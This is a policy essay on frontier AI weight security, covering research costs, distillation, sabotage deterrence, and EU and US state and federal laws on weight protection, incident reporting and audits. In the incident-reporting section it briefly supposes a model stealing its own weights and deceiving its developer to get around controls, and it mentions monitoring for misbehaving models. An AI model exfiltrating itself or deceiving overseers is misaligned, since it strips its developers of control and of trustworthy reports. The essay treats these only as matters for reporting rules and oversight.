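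Anthropic may have little time to improve its security. Its safety roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) says its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and the company expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements against theft and tampering, has a target date of 1 July 2027, and the company aims to complete only "a strong majority" of them. Anthropic had already postponed the deadline for its first study of extreme security from May to September 2026 to free staff for that list, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

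### The cost to research

Strict security slows research, and the delay may hurt a developer more than a theft would. Suppose a company leads its rivals by eight months and new security slows its work by 20 percent. After a year, the company is 2.4 months behind where it would have been. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worth the delay only if it lowers the chance of theft that year by at least 30 percentage points. Few measures could do that, so a company that cares only about its lead has a good reason to avoid the strictest levels. Those levels become worthwhile when the harm a theft would do to other people is also counted.

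Few measurements exist of the overhead that security measures add. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. That would be far more than the few percent that well-tuned confidential computing adds when serving a model, although OpenAI also uses the monitoring to detect misbehaving models. Anthropic has run some of its work in prototype isolated environments to find out how much productivity it would lose, but has not published the result.

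A developer can limit the damage by applying the strictest level to very few models. It can also set different levels for different assets. RAND suggests that a company might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

### Free models and imitations

Another objection is that secrecy delays access to a model's capabilities only briefly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that is still roughly true, a thief gets those capabilities only a few months before a comparable model can be downloaded for free.

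This strengthens the case for cheap measures that slow theft down, such as egress limits. If copying the weights takes months, an open-weight model of similar quality might appear before the thief has finished. Spending heavily to keep such a model secret for ten years is harder to justify.

But an average lag in test scores is a poor guide to the lag in a particular dangerous ability. A few months can matter a great deal if companies use them to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. The comparison also covers only released models, whereas the most valuable target may be an internal one that no open-weight model will match for some time. And developers of open-weight models may stop publishing them once they become dangerous enough.

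Rivals can also imitate a model by distillation, training their own on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens at 2 bytes each, the answers would total about 32 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of the size of a 2-terabyte model. A limit designed to stop the theft of weights would do little to stop distillation, especially since the answers are traffic the service is supposed to send.

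A related attack, model extraction, recovers some of a model's weights from its answers. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They did not recover the other layers, and providers have since restricted the outputs that made the attack possible.

The imitator still needs chips, a capable model of its own and months of work, and the result is usually weaker than the original. The imitator's model also learns only from the answers that the service's safeguards allow, while a thief with the weights can remove those safeguards and get the rest. Developers can respond to distillation by checking who their customers are and blocking suspicious patterns of questions. How much distillation matters also depends on the model. Anthropic dropped protection against it from its lower security standard in October 2024 because the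 models under that standard had not reached harmful thresholds.

Distillation weakens the case for expensive weight security when a model is public and its main value is commercial. It matters much less for models used only inside the company.

### Ideas that leak

Research ideas leak more easily than weights. The experts RAND consulted rated attacks through people or careless procedures as highly feasible even for amateurs. At the rate of improvement RAND reports, a rival that obtained two years of unpublished methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. A company that secures its weights but lets its methods leak therefore still helps rivals build their next models.

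RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only the ideas their work requires. The two lower levels of protection for ideas cost little. The two highest levels would require companies to restrict researchers' travel and conversations, and would probably harm productivity more than protecting weights at those levels would. In February 2026, Anthropic listed identifying and better protecting its most valuable ideas as one of seven candidate security projects, but it chose to begin with others.

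The weights are still worth protecting even if the ideas behind them leak. A thief with only the ideas needs data, chips and perhaps months of training, while a thief with the weights can use the model the same day. Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to manage the training. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the ideas behind them, so RAND treats weight security as the foundation and adds protection for ideas on top.

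### Sabotage by rival states

States that can't steal a model may try to destroy it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They reason that a state with far superior AI could overpower its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. To prevent either outcome, rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect it to deter states from racing for dominance.

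If they are right, the most advanced models need protection from destruction at least as much as from theft, and the risk of having to pay to replace a model comes from sabotage as well as accidents and ransomware. If the owner keeps recent offline copies, a saboteur gains little by wiping checkpoints and would do more harm by secretly corrupting the data or the calculations. Copies of the weights also can't replace chips destroyed by bombs.

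This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can see how far a project has got and can sabotage it. Perfect security would remove their less drastic options and might leave them to choose between accepting defeat and bombing the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to agree on what would provoke an attack, let rivals verify some of what they are doing, and build data centres away from cities. They still favour protecting weights from terrorists and other rogue actors.

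The theory may overestimate how well sabotage works. Rivals might not recognise the decisive project in time, especially if the last steps require a few ideas rather than a new building. Developers can spread training over several sites, and a state might doubt that a delay of some months is worth the risk of war. The theory also doesn't give a developer a reason to leave its models exposed, because checkpoints that a foreign government can destroy are also vulnerable to extortion gangs and faulty scripts.

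## What laws and outside checks require

A developer can rewrite its own security policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but a government can fine it for breaking a law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the security of model weights. None of these laws requires a particular security level, and only the EU's requires the protection to be adequate.

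### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the duty has applied to every company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission enforces it, and since August 2026 has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

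The word "adequate" gives a company little guidance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) accepted only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how it does so.

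Under the code, a developer sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. These attackers must include insiders and outsiders other than states. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains that the right measures depend on this goal. They include protecting unreleased parameters and preventing unauthorised network access. The chapter also covers physical security, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

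This minimum covers much the same attackers as RAND's SL3. A March 2025 draft named SL3 as the lowest acceptable level, but the final code doesn't require developers to use RAND's scale. A company can therefore claim to meet its goal without adopting any particular set of controls, and the Commission has to judge whether the claim is true.

### Three American states

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois followed with SB 315. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

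The three laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. In all three states, the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The laws don't define "unreleased", but the sensible reading is that it covers all weights the company hasn't published, including those of a model it sells access to over the internet.

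| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the weight-security rule binds | Providers of models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What it demands | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | A published account of how the company secures its weights, and compliance with it | The same, "in detail" | The same as California, and a yearly audit |
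| Who checks | The European Commission | The Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | An independent auditor, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

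Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the requirements for the framework and the audits both start on 1 January 2028. DLA Piper's summary mentions that date only for the audits, which makes the Act seem to start sooner than it does. In 2027, large developers in Illinois will mainly have to file a disclosure statement with the state, report serious incidents and publish reports on new models.

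Each company decides what its framework says. Akerman, another law firm, loosely compares the Illinois law to securities law, which requires companies to disclose what they do and leaves the public to judge it. A developer complies if it describes weak security and provides it, but breaks the law if it promises strong security and falls short, so a cautious lawyer may advise promising less. The public also can't judge every detail, because all three states let companies black out information to protect their cybersecurity. That would cover a figure such as Anthropic's undisclosed egress limit.

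The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU and up to $3 million, or 0.03 percent of its revenue, for one repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

Computing power is also a crude way to decide which models need protection. The small virus-designing model described earlier would fall below every threshold. At the rate of improvement RAND reports, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with an eighth of the computing power, far below the American limit. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a public collection, offers a partial remedy by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

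### Thefts that nobody has to report

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign spy copies a model and his agency runs it in secret, the company doesn't have to tell the state unless the theft leads to an injury or a catastrophe. Even if the theft does cause harm, it may be impossible to trace that harm to the stolen copy.

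A theft by the model itself could be reportable even if no one is hurt. A separate part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. Illinois and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allow 72 hours. All three allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code is stricter about theft. Its signatories agree to report a serious security breach involving their model, including exfiltration of the weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been injured.

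### The Illinois audit

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. Illinois does, and the process works like this:

1. Every year from 2028, the developer hires an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer shows the auditor the unredacted documents. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies, which keeps the audit from creating another target for spies.
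3. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor has to check whether the company follows its own framework. If the framework promises encrypted weights and two-person approval for copies, the auditor can check both, but does not have to find out whether an intelligence agency could get past them. The law calls for auditors to have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, who may know little about breaking into a data centre. A developer could write RAND's SL3 controls into its framework to get a more useful audit, but it would then risk a fine for every control it missed.

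### Federal action

The American government briefly tried to control weights through export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to most countries. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it would withdraw the rule.

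The main federal measures since then have been voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World (2026). The order covers models based on their skill at cyberattacks, which the government measures with a classified benchmark. The developer doesn't have to make another copy of the weights if officials test the model through an interface, but if officials want the weights themselves, their computers have to be as secure as the developer's.

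On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it will improve the security of model weights only if the companies make that security part of their internal controls.

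In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of "overlays" for AI, which select and adapt security controls from its catalogue for five uses, including AI development. An overlay could give auditors the common standard they lack, but it binds a private company only if a law or contract refers to it.

Federal policy may also weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an earlier executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The paper names New York's and California's laws as likely targets. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress. Illinois's law lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, provided that rule also requires independent audits.

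### Theft, tampering and destruction

The state laws cover theft ("transfer") and tampering ("modification"). A lawyer could argue that deleting the weights is also a modification, but none of the three laws mentions backups or recovery. A developer could describe its access controls, leave out backups and still comply. Illinois requires a company to keep each audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but doesn't require it to keep a backup of the model.

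The EU AI Act's wording is broader. Its duty to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for a model and its data centre could reasonably include protection from sabotage. However, the Act's introductory text on this duty mentions leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and theft, but not recovery. Its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, do mention backups, but only as one way to make a system robust.

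Some laws already require organizations to back up data or be able to restore it. The rules under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, require hospitals to keep retrievable exact copies of electronic patient records. The GDPR requires companies, where appropriate, to be able to restore personal data promptly after an incident. This requirement can cover an AI developer's stored user conversations, but it will rarely help protect model weights.

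The lack of a backup requirement is easier to defend for model weights than for patient records. A patient suffers if a hospital loses her file, whereas the loss of a model mainly hurts its owner, who already has good reason to back it up. Theft, by contrast, can harm people who have no say in the company's security. The argument weakens once hospitals and public agencies depend on a model. A rule requiring one tested offline copy would then cost the developer very little compared with the harm it could prevent.

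### What makes security rules work

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health care, electricity and other sectors. They found that such rules need a capable overseer, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement, and that fewer companies complied where one of these was weak.

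An overseer needs legal powers and enough staff. Not every electricity company followed the industry's voluntary standards, and after the 2003 blackout Congress made them enforceable. In health care, the federal office that enforces HIPAA was at one point down to 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. Sixty would be plenty for the few companies that build frontier models. New York and Illinois will charge developers for oversight, so their agencies should be able to afford some staff, but they may still struggle to hire people who can judge whether a weight enclave is secure.

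The state laws are weakest in what they require companies to do. In California, New York and Illinois, a company has to write a plan, but no official has to approve it. The rules for chemical plants set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and officials reviewed each plant's plan for meeting them. The EU's approach is closer to the chemical plant rules, because the Commission can decide that a company's security is inadequate.

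Outside checks matter because companies often overrate their own security. Health organisations at first assessed their own compliance with HIPAA, but when officials began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also vouched for their own security until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts. California and New York still rely largely on what developers publish and what employees report, so Illinois's audit is an improvement despite its narrow scope.

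The nuclear regulator can enforce its rules by revoking a plant's licence. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but developers can file one without a security inspection. In Illinois, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model from the EU market, which is a much more serious threat.

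Mitch and colleagues also sketch a stricter federal law. Developers would have to report any significant unauthorised access or exfiltration within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. Government hackers would test their defences, and the regulator could halt training. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. But Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the cap would be $10 million, so the daily fines would add nothing. Even this law might not cover destruction, since the sample standard for weights covers only unauthorised access, exfiltration and tampering.

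Few companies publish data on how well their defences work, so Mitch and colleagues could not determine which rules protect best. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Their four elements are better at explaining why companies obey security rules than why attacks fail.

### Checklists and judgement

A common objection to detailed rules is that companies follow them without thinking further about security. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may assume they are secure once they have completed the prescribed steps. A rule can also suit one site but not another. For example, a rule requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals would force a university to fence off an open campus when better locks on one building would work.

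Flexible rules give a company more room to underinvest, and the regulator needs experts to review every plan. Flexible rules can also be harder to follow. A security manager who worked under the detailed requirements for classified information found them easier to follow because they left so little open, and small medical practices struggled to write the risk assessments that HIPAA requires. That difficulty matters less for frontier developers, which have money and security teams.

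RAND cautions that its security levels are not a compliance regime, and this still applies now that it has published detailed controls for SL3. If a legislature copied those controls into a statute, they would stay fixed while attackers kept finding new methods. Officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.

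Mitch and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with fixed controls for the basics and required results for the harder problems. For example, a law could require encryption and a list of every copy of the weights, because an inspector can check both. It could also require the company to withstand a certain class of attacker. The company would have to let skilled outsiders test this by trying to steal the weights or destroy every copy of a test model, and it could fail even with all the required controls in place.
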